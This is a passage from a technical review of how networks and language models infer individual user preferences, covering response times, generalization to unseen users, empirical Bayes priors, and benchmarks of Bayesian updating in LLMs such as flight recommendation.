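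Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that the error of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. In the one-feature example, their large-sample formulas imply the following numbers of answers for estimating θ with a standard error of 0.5:

| θ | Choices only | Choices and response times |
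|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 17 |
| 4 | 226 | 33 |

Their method estimates the expected response time from the features of the options, so it does not need several people to answer the same question. Its loss function is designed so that small errors in this estimate hardly affect the rewards it learns. However, it learns one reward function for everybody, so it would need changes to infer an individual's θ.

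Li and colleagues tested the use of response times on three data sets of real decisions. They fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant and simulated a program that searches for that person's favorite option within a fixed total time. The program made consistently fewer errors when it used response times. It made little difference whether the program was given the part of each response time that the person spent taking in the question. Because the simulated answers came from the drift-diffusion model, these tests show how useful response times are if the model is right. Response times from paid online workers, whose attention varies, may be less reliable. Sawarni and colleagues add that, for text, the time before people start deciding may depend on the passage, so an answer can be slow because the text is long.

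### Two experiments on unseen people

Sun and colleagues tested their argument in a simulation with known θ. They drew the training population from two Gaussian groups and the unseen people from a third. Besides the linear network, they trained GPT-2, a standard transformer with 124 million parameters. The table shows the share of choices predicted correctly.

| Network and input | Same groups as in training | Unseen group |
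|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, choices only | 0.936 | 0.783 |
| GPT-2, choices only | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| Linear attention, with response times | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| GPT-2, with response times | 0.905 | 0.875 |

Without response times, both networks did much worse on the unseen group than on the familiar ones. Adding response times almost closed this gap, although accuracy on the familiar groups fell slightly. Sun and colleagues conclude from GPT-2's result that the problem is the information in binary choices, not the network's capacity.

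The result does not support that conclusion. Theorem 2 does not apply to GPT-2, which has many nonlinear layers. If the linear decoder were the main obstacle, GPT-2 should have lost less accuracy than the linear network, but it lost more. Accuracy is also a poor test of the theorem, which concerns probabilities. In the one-feature example, the linear network always identifies the option the person is more likely to choose, however wrong its probabilities are.

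GPT-2's result shows that a capable transformer trained on two groups can fail on a third. One plausible reason is that a network can do well in such training by identifying which of the two groups a person belongs to, without learning a method that works for any θ. Fitting an ordinary logistic regression to the same choices by the unseen people would help distinguish the explanations. If it predicted their other choices well, the choices contained enough information and GPT-2 had not learned to use it. The networks with response times also had other advantages, since their inputs averaged several simulated people's answers to each question and their training used squared error instead of log loss. Response times may therefore account for only part of the improvement.

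The second experiment used real choices by 42 people, each of whom answered between 60 and 200 questions. Every option was a pair of foods, of which the participant would receive one at random. The features came from the participant's own earlier ratings of the foods, so θ described how a person combined ratings under risk more than which foods they liked. Sun and colleagues held out a small group of participants as the unseen type and gave GPT-2 4, 8 or 16 example choices:

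| Input and test group | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, familiar | 0.606 | 0.679 | 0.675 |
| Choices only, unseen | 0.581 | 0.625 | 0.631 |
| With response times, familiar | 0.633 | 0.681 | 0.710 |
| With response times, unseen | 0.605 | 0.667 | 0.705 |

With 16 examples, adding response times raised accuracy on the unseen group by about seven percentage points and reduced the accuracy gap between the groups from 4.4 points to 0.5. With four examples, response times made little difference to the gap. Giving GPT-2 more choices without response times raised its accuracy on the unseen group from 0.581 to 0.631, which suggests that binary choices alone allowed some adaptation to new people.

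## The training population as a prior, and people who fall outside it

A network learns its prior from the people in its training data. If 10% of them like spicy food, the network starts with a 10% probability that any new user does, whether or not its designer chose that figure. A new user can differ from the training population in four ways. Their preferences may be rare in that population, their preferences may be absent from it, they may choose differently from people in it who have the same preferences, or they may answer different questions, or more questions, than anyone did in training.

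### Four ways to differ

Suppose that spice-haters and indifferent users each make up 45% of the training population and spice-lovers only 10%. After two choices of A, exact inference gives a probability of 0.638 for a third choice of A, compared with 0.779 when the three groups have equal shares. For a spice-lover, whose true rate is 0.881, the forecast starts too low but rises toward that rate with more choices. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of θ = 2 against θ = 0 by 0.881 / 0.5, or 1.76, so two or three extra choices of A offset the smaller share.

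If the training population has no spice-lovers, more choices do not correct the forecast. With the other two types at 50% each, the forecast for a user who keeps choosing A rises to 0.5 and stays there, because θ = 0 is the closest type available.

| Choices of A in a row | Equal shares | 10% spice-lovers | No spice-lovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.367 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.779 | 0.638 | 0.480 |
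| 5 | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.879 | 0.875 | 0.500 |

These errors come from the prior, which describes the assumed population. Replacing the network with a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler that uses the same prior would produce the same errors for the spice-lover.

Extrapolation error arises where training data are scarce. In the population without spice-lovers, about one user in 2,000 chooses A ten times in a row, and nearly all of these users are indifferent and picked A each time by luck. 28% of real spice-lovers would produce this history. Exact inference gives it a forecast of 0.5, but a network trained on 10,000 simulated users has had only about five examples of it in training, so its output could be well above or below 0.5. An output of 0.7 would be an extrapolation error of 0.2, but it would be a better forecast for the spice-lover than the exact answer.

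A person may also have a familiar θ but make choices that don't follow the assumed choice model. A spice-lover who answers half the questions without reading them picks A 69% of the time. This rate is closer in KL divergence to the indifferent type's 50% than to the spice-lover's 88%. With enough choices, exact inference under the Bradley-Terry model therefore assigns nearly all the probability to the indifferent type. The error comes from misspecification of the choice model, and a sampler would again have the same error.

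When questions are unfamiliar or histories are longer than those in training, the error comes only from the network. If the dishes in every training pair differ by one unit of spiciness and those in a new pair differ by five, a sampler uses the new number in the choice model, but the network has to extrapolate.

Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Universal priors* how a transformer can give observations too little weight when its input is longer than those it was trained on. If the transformer has no position information and uses only softmax attention and operations on each input separately, its output depends only on the proportions of the observations, as in networks that average over choices. When such a network has learned to handle n observations and receives a larger number m, it treats them as n observations in the same proportions, which produces a fractional posterior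 where each observation counts as n/m of one. In the spice example with equal shares, a network trained only on histories of two choices would be too uncertain about a user with twenty As, giving a forecast of 0.779 when exact inference gives 0.881.

| How the person differs | Would a sampler with the same prior and choice model err? | Do more choices help? |
|---|---|---|
| Type rare in training | Yes | Yes |
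| Type missing from training | Yes | No, the posterior settles on the closest type |
| Other way of choosing | Yes | Often not |
| Other questions or longer history | No | Not reliably |

### How many training people are enough

A prior that contains only the training people would be poor, since no new user is exactly like any of them. Several research groups have therefore tested whether transformers learn something broader. Most of their experiments use linear regression, where each task has its own weights. For preference inference, each task represents a person, the weights are that person's parameters θ, and each example is an option and the person's noisy rating of it.

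Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, drew M such people from a normal distribution, with eight features each. They then trained a transformer on fresh series of up to 16 ratings by these same M people. Two exact predictors served as yardsticks. One has a prior that contains only the M training people, each with equal probability. It estimates θ as a weighted average of theirs, with weights proportional to

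exp( −Σ (y − θᵢ·x)² / (2σ²) )

where θᵢ belongs to training person i, the sum runs over the ratings y seen so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The other predictor uses the full normal distribution as its prior. Its estimate is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit pulled slightly toward zero:

θ̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where each row of X holds the features of one rated option and y is the list of ratings.

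With up to about 64 people in the training set, the transformer made predictions close to those of the finite prior, predicting new ratings well for those people and badly for new people. With more people, its predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. Training longer, on more ratings from the same people, moved the network toward the finite prior below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 people, and toward ridge regression above it. This reversal is surprising because the finite prior always gives the lowest training loss. Above the threshold, the network predicted new people's ratings about as well as ridge regression, even when their θ lay halfway between those of two training people.

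The threshold depends on the problem and the network. It roughly doubled each time the number of features doubled (from 8 to 16 to 32), although the number of people needed to cover the space of possible θ grows exponentially with the number of features. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 people. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse.

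Two later studies dispute how long this ability lasts. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found that even transformers trained on many tasks drifted slowly toward the finite prior, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues reported. They model the drift as a competition between a predictor that memorizes the training tasks and one that uses the broad distribution behind them:

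log odds of memorizing = γ N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the loss is when the network memorizes, and ΔK measures how much more complex it is to store every training task. The constants α and γ, and a third inside ΔK, come from fitting the formula to trained networks. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As N grows, the loss term can overtake it, and the network then switches to memorizing. Adding people to the training set raises ΔK and also shrinks ΔL, because a prior made of enough closely spaced points is almost the same as the distribution they were drawn from. If ΔL becomes very small, the switch may take longer than anyone would train. Wider networks memorized more readily.

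Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds in the number of training chains. Their sequences came from Markov chains, in which the probability of each item depends only on the one before it, as it might for a diner who rarely orders the same dish twice in a row. Below the lower threshold, the network memorized the training chains. Between the two, it generalized for a while and then memorized, and the generalizing period grew roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the upper threshold. Above the upper threshold, the network seemed unable to store the chains, and generalization appeared to last. They present this permanence as a hypothesis, since no training run is infinitely long. It would be consistent with both the networks that drifted back to memorizing and those that never did.

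### How different the training people must be

In all these tests, the new people came from the same distribution as the training people. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead left a whole region out of the training distribution. They gave every θ length 1, so that each person was a point on a sphere, and drew the training people from a cap around one pole. The angle φ from the pole to the edge of the cap measured the diversity of the training people, with 180° for the full sphere. They then tested on people from all over the sphere, including close to the opposite pole.

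With ten features and noise-free ratings, networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° were accurate mainly inside the cap. Networks trained on larger caps were about equally accurate everywhere. Noise in the ratings moved the transition to about 135°, but changing the number of features or the network's depth did not move it noticeably.

An exact Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap gives zero probability to every θ outside it, so its estimate for a person at the opposite pole never moves past the cap's edge, however many ratings that person provides. The transformers did better than this predictor outside the cap. Inside small caps, they also did better than least squares when there were few ratings, so training on a narrow population helped for people who belonged to it.

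These results support narrow training data less than they seem to. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, and one of 135° covers more than 99%. If the questions vary equally in every direction, two people 120° apart disagree about which option is better in two thirds of all pairs. The training population therefore had to include people who disagreed with its central member more often than not. A product whose early users have broadly similar tastes would fall far short of this threshold. Having many users would not compensate. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training people, up to 2,048, and networks trained on small caps did poorly at the opposite pole at every number.

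They also cite studies in which transformers failed after other kinds of change. In one, the distribution of the inputs changed, which corresponds to asking different questions. In another, the rule connecting inputs to labels changed, as it would for people who choose differently. In a third, the new weights were orthogonal to all the training weights. Goddard and colleagues suggest that too little variety in the inputs may explain the first failure. In their own test, more variety improved performance, but the improvement was noisy.

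### In what sense the success is "non-Bayesian"

Raventós and colleagues call the behavior above their threshold non-Bayesian with respect to the training distribution. Predicting with the finite prior gives the lowest possible training loss. A network that predicts like ridge regression does not reach that minimum, and this is why it can help new people.

Ridge regression is still exact Bayesian inference under a normal prior. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions, and they treat a preference for simple solutions as part of the prior. The network is non-Bayesian relative to its finite training set, but it may still be doing Bayesian inference under a different prior.

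Raventós and colleagues found that the transformer predicted new people better than a prior that replaces each training person with a Gaussian cloud, even at the width that gave the best predictions for those people. Imprecise memory of the training people would therefore not by itself explain the transformer's accuracy. Goddard and colleagues' networks are harder to interpret, because nobody has identified a prior that would reproduce their accuracy outside the cap.

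The nominal training prior therefore does not fully determine how a network will predict the choices of a type missing from its training data. Suppose a network learned to treat every rate of choosing A between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After ten choices of A, it would forecast 11/12, or 0.917, and its forecasts for a spice-lover would approach the true 0.881 as more choices accumulated. A network that learned only the two types in its training data would keep forecasting 0.5. Both are exact Bayesian predictors, but for different priors, and only tests on people outside the training population can show which one a given network resembles.

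### From ratings to choices

Without noise, ten ratings are enough to calculate ten weights exactly, but a choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. A network whose method works for new people when it is given ratings may therefore fail for them when it is given choices.

Some of the experiments are closer to choices. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two predictors in a task where a network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from an urn, given the earlier draws. An urn with eight colors is like a person who repeatedly picks from the same eight dishes. The broad predictor gives each dish the probability (times chosen + 1) / (total choices + 8), and training on more urns moved networks toward it. Gibson and colleagues' chains also produce one of a fixed set of outcomes at each step. The options have no features in either task, so the network cannot learn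 from one dish what a person will think of another.

Goddard and colleagues repeated their cap experiment with two labels instead of ratings and found the transition at about 135°. The labels always matched the sign of θ·x, so the simulated people chose without error, like Zhang and Cao's, rather than noisily as in a Bradley-Terry model. None of these studies varied the number or range of people in the training data while using noisy choices between options with features. A transition is therefore likely in that setting too, but the numbers are unlikely to be the same. Sun and colleagues' results for the unseen group show that a transformer trained on choices can also fail to make the transition.

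The amount of data per person also differs. Raventós and colleagues simulated new ratings at every training step, so even with 16,384 training people, their network saw about 7,800 fresh series of ratings from each. With only about 20 comparisons per person, as in PRISM, a network cannot learn any individual's preferences precisely, and training repeatedly on the same records causes ordinary overfitting, which simulating new ratings avoids.

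When the choices are simulated, a designer can keep the network from memorizing individuals by drawing a new θ for every training user. The designer still has to choose the prior, and its shape then matters more than the number of users.

### Learning the population from the people in it

Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from data on the people whose parameters we want to infer, as Braun and McAuliffe did for shoppers. Amortized methods can do this by training one network on many possible populations or by correcting the training population in rounds.

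Cannella and colleagues study a network trained on many populations. Their data are counts, such as the number of purchases each customer makes in a month, and θ is the customer's average rate. For each training batch, they first draw a population, made up of a few random rates that each apply to a random share of customers, and then draw n customers from it. The network receives all n counts at once and estimates all n rates, so it can use the whole group to infer which population the customers came from.

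The exact Bayesian estimator for this training scheme provably works for any population whose rates lie below a known limit. Its extra squared error, compared with a statistician who knows the true population, falls almost as fast as 1/n. The posterior over populations concentrates on the true one as n grows, so the estimator adapts to populations that never occurred in training. The proof assumes that the network has learned to reproduce this estimator, and the number of training batches that would guarantee this grows faster than any power of n.

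The earlier *Solving Empirical Bayes via Transformers* (2025) tested such networks on an unfamiliar family of populations and found errors comparable to those of the best classical method, which refits the population to each data set. The networks also improved on sequences longer than those in training, but the classical method improved more. A similar network for preferences would take a whole group's choices as input, which is possible for a retailer with a database but not for an app that keeps each user's data on their phone.

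Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, published in July 2026, keep the usual kind of inference network, which handles one person at a time, and change the simulated people it learns from. They start from an identity. If the prior is correct for a population, then averaging the posteriors of everyone in the population gives back the prior:

p(θ) = average over people of p(θ | that person's choices)

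If the prior is wrong, the average usually differs from it and gives a better prior. The method applies this repeatedly:

1. Train a network by neural posterior estimation on people simulated from a broad initial prior.
2. Pick a real person at random, run their choices through the network, and draw a θ from its output.
3. Simulate new choices for an invented person with that θ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and train the network on the resulting pairs of θ and choices.
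5. Return to step 2 with the new network, for a set number of rounds.

Picking a person at random and then drawing θ from that person's posterior is the same as drawing from the average posterior, so the method doesn't need a formula for the new prior.

In the spice example, suppose the real population has equal shares of the three types, but the initial prior is 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Every user chooses twice between A and B. With exact posteriors and many users, the average posterior is 0.358, 0.485 and 0.157 after one round, and 0.292, 0.477 and 0.231 after three. The forecast for a user who chose A twice rises from 0.638 to 0.679 after one round and 0.720 after three, and approaches 0.779 with further rounds.

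### When the rounds lead to the right prior

Shen and colleagues prove that in this idealized version, with exact posteriors and unlimited people, every round brings the distribution of simulated choices at least as close to the real one as before, and that the two eventually match. The prior can still be wrong when they match. If each user makes only one choice between A and B, a population of indifferent users produces 50% A, and so does an equal mix of spice-haters and spice-lovers. The method cannot distinguish the two populations, and it stops at whichever matching prior it reaches.

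Their condition for finding the correct prior rules out such cases. For any two priors p₁ and p₂, it requires

KL(p₁(θ) ‖ p₂(θ)) ≤ (1/λ) × KL(p₁(choices) ‖ p₂(choices))

so that priors that differ a lot must also produce noticeably different choices. The number λ is at most 1. If the condition holds, the KL divergence from the true prior to the current one shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − λ in each round. With λ = 0.1, it takes at most 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial divergence. Few choices per person make λ small or the condition false.

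The divergence must also be finite at the start, so the initial prior has to give some probability to everything the real population contains. If the prior gives spice-lovers zero probability, every exact posterior does too, and so does every average of those posteriors. Empirical Bayes can therefore correct the share of a rare type but cannot add a missing one, which is a reason to start with a broad prior.

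Shen and colleagues tested the practical version on five simulators with known parameters, none of which involves choices. They compared it with a network that kept the initial prior and one trained on the true prior. The figures below are mean squared errors, except in the last column, which gives the share of the gap in error between the initial and true priors that the learned prior closed.

| Simulator | Fixed prior | Learned prior | True prior | Gap closed |
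|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Gaussian | 0.410 | 0.034 | 0.033 | nearly 100% |
| Oscillator | 0.057 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 89% |
| Nonlinear regression | 2.499 | 1.181 | 0.267 | 59% |
| Population genetics | 4.641 | 2.400 | 0.687 | 57% |
| Predator and prey | 0.569 | 0.371 | 0.006 | 35% |

The learned prior was better every time, but in the predator-prey model its error was still about 60 times that of the true prior. Part of the gain may come from a better-trained network rather than a better prior. Each round of training used only 400 simulated pairs, and a broad prior spreads them over many values of θ that no real unit has. Learning the prior moves the simulations to where the real data are.

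### Choosing cameras

One of Shen and colleagues' two studies with real data concerns preferences. It uses a survey in which people repeatedly chose among digital cameras or declined them all. R Documentation's *Conjoint Survey Data for Digital Cameras* lists 332 respondents, with 16 menus each and four cameras per menu. The cameras differ in brand, price and features such as zoom and wifi. Shen and colleagues used the multinomial logit as the choice model. Their initial prior gave most weights a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and required the weight on price to be negative, so that a higher price could only make a camera less attractive.

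The networks received a person's first few choices, and the test measured how much probability they gave to that person's choices on the last four menus. A third method fitted a separate logit model to each person, with only a weak penalty on large weights. With few choices, this method did poorly and the network with the fixed prior predicted best. The network with the learned prior improved as the number of choices grew, and it predicted best with nine to twelve.

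This order is unexpected, because a good prior should matter most when a person has made few choices. Shen and colleagues explain that the population's shape becomes clear only when each person's choices contain enough information. As the one-choice example shows, many priors can fit the first choices equally well but give different predictions for later ones. Errors in the network could add to the problem, since each round draws its simulated people from the previous network's output. A service could avoid the problem by learning the prior from customers who have made many choices, then applying the trained network to new users. The study did not test this, since everyone in it had the same number of choices at each stage.

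It also did not include an explicit sampler. The multinomial logit has a simple formula, so Markov chain Monte Carlo could estimate the population and each person's θ together. Without that comparison, we cannot separate the benefit of learning a prior from the drawbacks of using an inference network to learn it. Shen and colleagues designed their method for simulators without such a formula, where this alternative is unavailable.

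The survey data exclude some of the people who would have tested the priors hardest. According to R Documentation, these are respondents who declined every camera, always picked the same brand, always picked the highest price or seemed to answer at random. Someone who always buys the most expensive camera may have a θ to which the initial prior gives no probability, and someone who answers at random does not choose as the model predicts for a person with strong preferences. A deployed network would also receive choices from such people.

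## Language models that infer a user's preferences during a conversation

The inference networks for the camera survey receive each option as a fixed list of features. A shopper talking to a chatbot may reject a camera because it is too heavy for a hiking trip, a reason the list does not include. A large language model can process that remark along with the choice. Its training text also contains much about what people want, so it starts a conversation with something like a prior. But its developers trained it to continue text and follow instructions, and nothing guarantees that it updates its predictions by Bayes' rule.

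### Tests that every Bayesian predictor passes

Nobody can read a language model's prior or choice model from its weights, so researchers usually have no exact posterior to compare with the model's inferences. They can still test whether the model has the properties that every Bayesian predictor has when a person's tastes are stable.

The martingale test checks the property that makes simulated future choices valid: adding a model's own guesses to the history must not change its forecasts on average. This must hold for every later choice:

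P(choice n + k is A | first n choices) = P(choice n + 1 is A | first n choices), for every k ≥ 1

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.779 for a user's third choice. If it then gives A a probability of 0.900 for the next choice after a simulated A, and 0.632 after a simulated B, its average forecast is 0.779 × 0.900 + 0.221 × 0.632 = 0.841. The forecast has risen by 0.062 without any new evidence from the user. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this an introspective hallucination.

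The order test compares histories that contain the same choices in different orders. In the three-type example, the forecast should be 0.5 whether the user chose A and then B or B and then A. A model that gives recent choices more weight would favor the option the user chose last.

A third test measures how quickly uncertainty shrinks. Suppose the prior over a user's rate of choosing A is uniform between 0 and 1, and the user chooses A half the time. The posterior standard deviation is then 0.139 after 10 choices and 0.076 after 40, so four times as many choices roughly halve the uncertainty. The tester can estimate a language model's posterior standard deviation from simulated future choices.

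A model that predicts 0.5 whatever the user chooses passes the martingale and order tests, because it behaves like a Bayesian who is certain that θ = 0. The tests detect incoherent updating, so they are little help in identifying a model that fails to learn. They also apply only when tastes are stable, so a model that predicts that diners will tire of curry should fail the order test.

Falck and colleagues applied the martingale and uncertainty tests to Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using three kinds of synthetic data from known sources. The average forecasts stayed roughly constant over short simulated continuations but drifted over longer ones, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink as it would in a Bayesian reference model. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. As an example of why this matters, they describe a clinical trial in which a language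 model fills in the results of 50 missing patients. The forecast for a patient should be the same whether the model fills in that patient first or last, but it can differ if the model fails the martingale test.

### Giving the language model only small questions

One response is to keep Bayes' rule outside the language model. Choudhury and colleagues did this in BED-LLM, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, describe how it plays Twenty Questions, a game in which one player guesses an animal by asking yes-or-no questions:

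1. The language model lists animals that fit the answers so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
3. For each pair of an animal and a question, it gives the probability that the answer is yes.
4. Ordinary code combines these probabilities and picks the question with the highest expected information gain.

The code treats all remaining animals as equally likely, so the language model never has to state a whole posterior. It supplies only the likelihood. That is enough for the code, because the expected information gain of a question also equals

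H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ)

where H is entropy, measured here in bits, and the average runs over the current beliefs about θ. Asking a new user in the three-type example to choose between A and B yields 0.32 bits of information about their type. Asking a user who has already chosen A twice yields only 0.12 bits, so a program would do better to change the subject.

### Better guesses about the user, worse forecasts

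Researchers who design the task themselves can sometimes compute the exact posterior. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) did so for coin flips and movie ratings in *BayesBench*. They tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After each piece of evidence, they asked a multiple-choice question and read the probability the model gave each answer letter. They repeated each question with the answers in different positions because models tend to favor certain letters.

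In the coin task, a model saw up to 100 flips, one per message, and predicted the next. With a uniform prior, the exact probability of heads is (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), so 75 heads in 100 flips give 0.745. All the models' forecasts tended to move in the right direction, but the smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5, and the larger models' often went too far and approached 0 or 1.

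The movie task is closer to preference inference. The model received a description of four types of viewer, based on real ratings, and then 50 ratings from one new viewer. It had to infer the viewer's type and predict their rating of another movie. Codes replaced the movies' titles and genres so that the model could not use prior knowledge of the films. Samanta and colleagues compared its answers with the exact posterior using total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. On their scale from 0 to 100, the distance from equal thirds to the three-type posterior after two choices of A would be 41.

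| Model | Distance for the viewer's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest models came closest to the right beliefs about the viewer, but within each family, larger models gave less accurate probabilities for the next rating. Overconfidence is a likely reason. If a model puts nearly all its probability on four stars when the exact forecast is spread over three, four and five, its error is large. When asked for a rating, some models made smaller errors if the prompt named the viewer type they considered most likely, but the gains were small and uneven. Some error was unavoidable because the models received only each type's average ratings, while the exact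 calculation used the full distributions.

A conversation also differs from a list of choices because the model's own replies become part of what it reads later. Samanta and colleagues tested models on 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Each model either read the facts one by one or discussed them with a simulated poster. The models gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault when they discussed the facts than when they only read them. The largest models reduced this bias as more facts emerged, while smaller ones tended to keep it. A shopping assistant might also give too much weight to preferences it had suggested itself, but this experiment did not test that.

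### What reasoning and code change

The probabilities in BayesBench come from models released in 2024 that answered immediately. Newer models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and some can run code. Filbry and colleagues tested what difference these abilities make.

They first tested whether the models' probabilities were coherent, using 30 sets of questions about future events. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 on some day in 2026, but 90% that it would close below $140. The second event cannot be more probable than the first. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, most of the models' answers were inconsistent in this or a similar way. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini's rate of inconsistency fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B was inconsistent in only one of the 30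 cases. A service that asks a model about one customer's taste in several separate sessions could therefore form inconsistent beliefs about that customer.

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating in two settings. In Twenty Questions, they built the reference posterior from the model's own probabilities for each answer, so this test measured only whether the model was self-consistent. In a fictional laboratory called ProteinWorld, the model had to identify one of eight made-up proteins from up to six experiments. The prompt contained the prior and every distribution needed to calculate the exact posterior.

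Without reasoning, all five open models tested diverged from the reference after a few pieces of evidence. By the end, they gave the correct answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments did. In one example with four proteins, the exact posterior probabilities of the two most likely proteins were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and gave the exact values with reasoning. When it could reason, its updates in Twenty Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

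In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the likelihood has no closed form. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly determined that it needed a simulation, but it couldn't run one and made up the result. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it ruled out two proteins that were still plausible. With access to Python, it wrote a correct program, and its answer came close to the reference. The table shows one example.

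| Protein | Reference | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

The zeros would do the most harm in a long conversation, since no later evidence can undo them.

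Reasoning also reduced the need for BED-LLM's outside code. Filbry and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested it against a single prompt that asked the model to list animals, compare possible questions and pick the best one by itself. With three recent reasoning models, the prompt matched BED-LLM and sometimes did better.

A model that writes a simulation for each new case is no longer doing amortized inference. Even on the simple problems, the models kept checking correct answers for thousands of words. Filbry and colleagues gave the models the prior and the likelihood, whereas a shopping assistant would have to decide for itself how tastes vary and how consistently people choose. Their experiments did not involve preferences, so they did not test how well a reasoning model would make those decisions.

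### Recommending flights

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested preference inference directly in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, first released in 2025 and revised in January 2026. A language model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user. In each of five rounds, it recommends one of three flights, and the user then reveals which one they prefer. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price.

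Each user has four weights, one per feature, with possible values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 users, excluding the one with four zeros. Every user picks the flight with the highest θ·x and breaks ties at random.

With so few possible users, Qiu and colleagues could calculate the exact posterior. Their Bayesian reference starts with equal probabilities for all 624 and, after each choice, removes every θ that would have led to a different choice. It then recommends the flight that is best under the average of the remaining θ. Its accuracy on new sets of three flights was 58% after one round and 81% after five. Some uncertainty is unavoidable after five rounds, because five choices among three flights can produce at most 3⁵ = 243 different histories, while the 624 users have 544 distinct sets of preferences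 (halving all the weights doesn't change which flight is best).

A model can sometimes do better than the reference, which Qiu and colleagues treat as an upper limit. The reference bases its recommendations on the average of the user's possible weights, weighted by their probability. If there is a 60% chance that a user's weight on price is −0.5 and a 40% chance that it is 1, the average is 0.1. The reference would then recommend the more expensive of two otherwise identical flights, although the user probably prefers the cheaper one.

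The language models did much worse. Picking at random would give 33%.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
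| Bayesian reference | 58% | 81% |

The figures for people come from 720 volunteers who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. Gemma 2 9B's score did not measurably improve after four additional choices, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds did not help. Its score stayed at 39% when it was asked to reason step by step. Reasoning had a large effect in Filbry and colleagues' tests, but the newer models in those tests were trained to reason at length and Gemma 2 was not. None of the models in the table is among the strongest available in October 2026, so their scores do not show how current models would perform.

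Poor inference only partly explains Gemma's failure. Like the models in the movie task, it did not reliably use the information it had about the user. Qiu and colleagues also prompted it to rate the user's preference for each feature on a scale from 1 to 5, and used its probabilities for the five ratings to calculate recommendations outside the model. These were right 48% of the time, compared with 37% for Gemma's own recommendations. When the researchers gave Gemma the exact posterior in words, its own recommendations were still right only 38% of the time.

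### Learning from educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then trained three of the smaller models on simulated conversations, ten for each of the 624 users. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user preferred. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it made the same recommendations as the Bayesian reference, including its mistakes. The table shows accuracy after one round and after five.

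| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained to imitate the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Imitating the reference works better than training on correct answers, even though the reference is often wrong in the early rounds. Users with the same history can prefer different flights, so the correct answers conflict. The reference gives the same recommendation for all of them, which provides a less noisy training signal, much as full posteriors did for Dubey and colleagues' network. By the log-loss argument, enough correct answers should also teach a network to make Bayesian predictions. However, Qiu and colleagues saw no significant improvement when they added more training conversations, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

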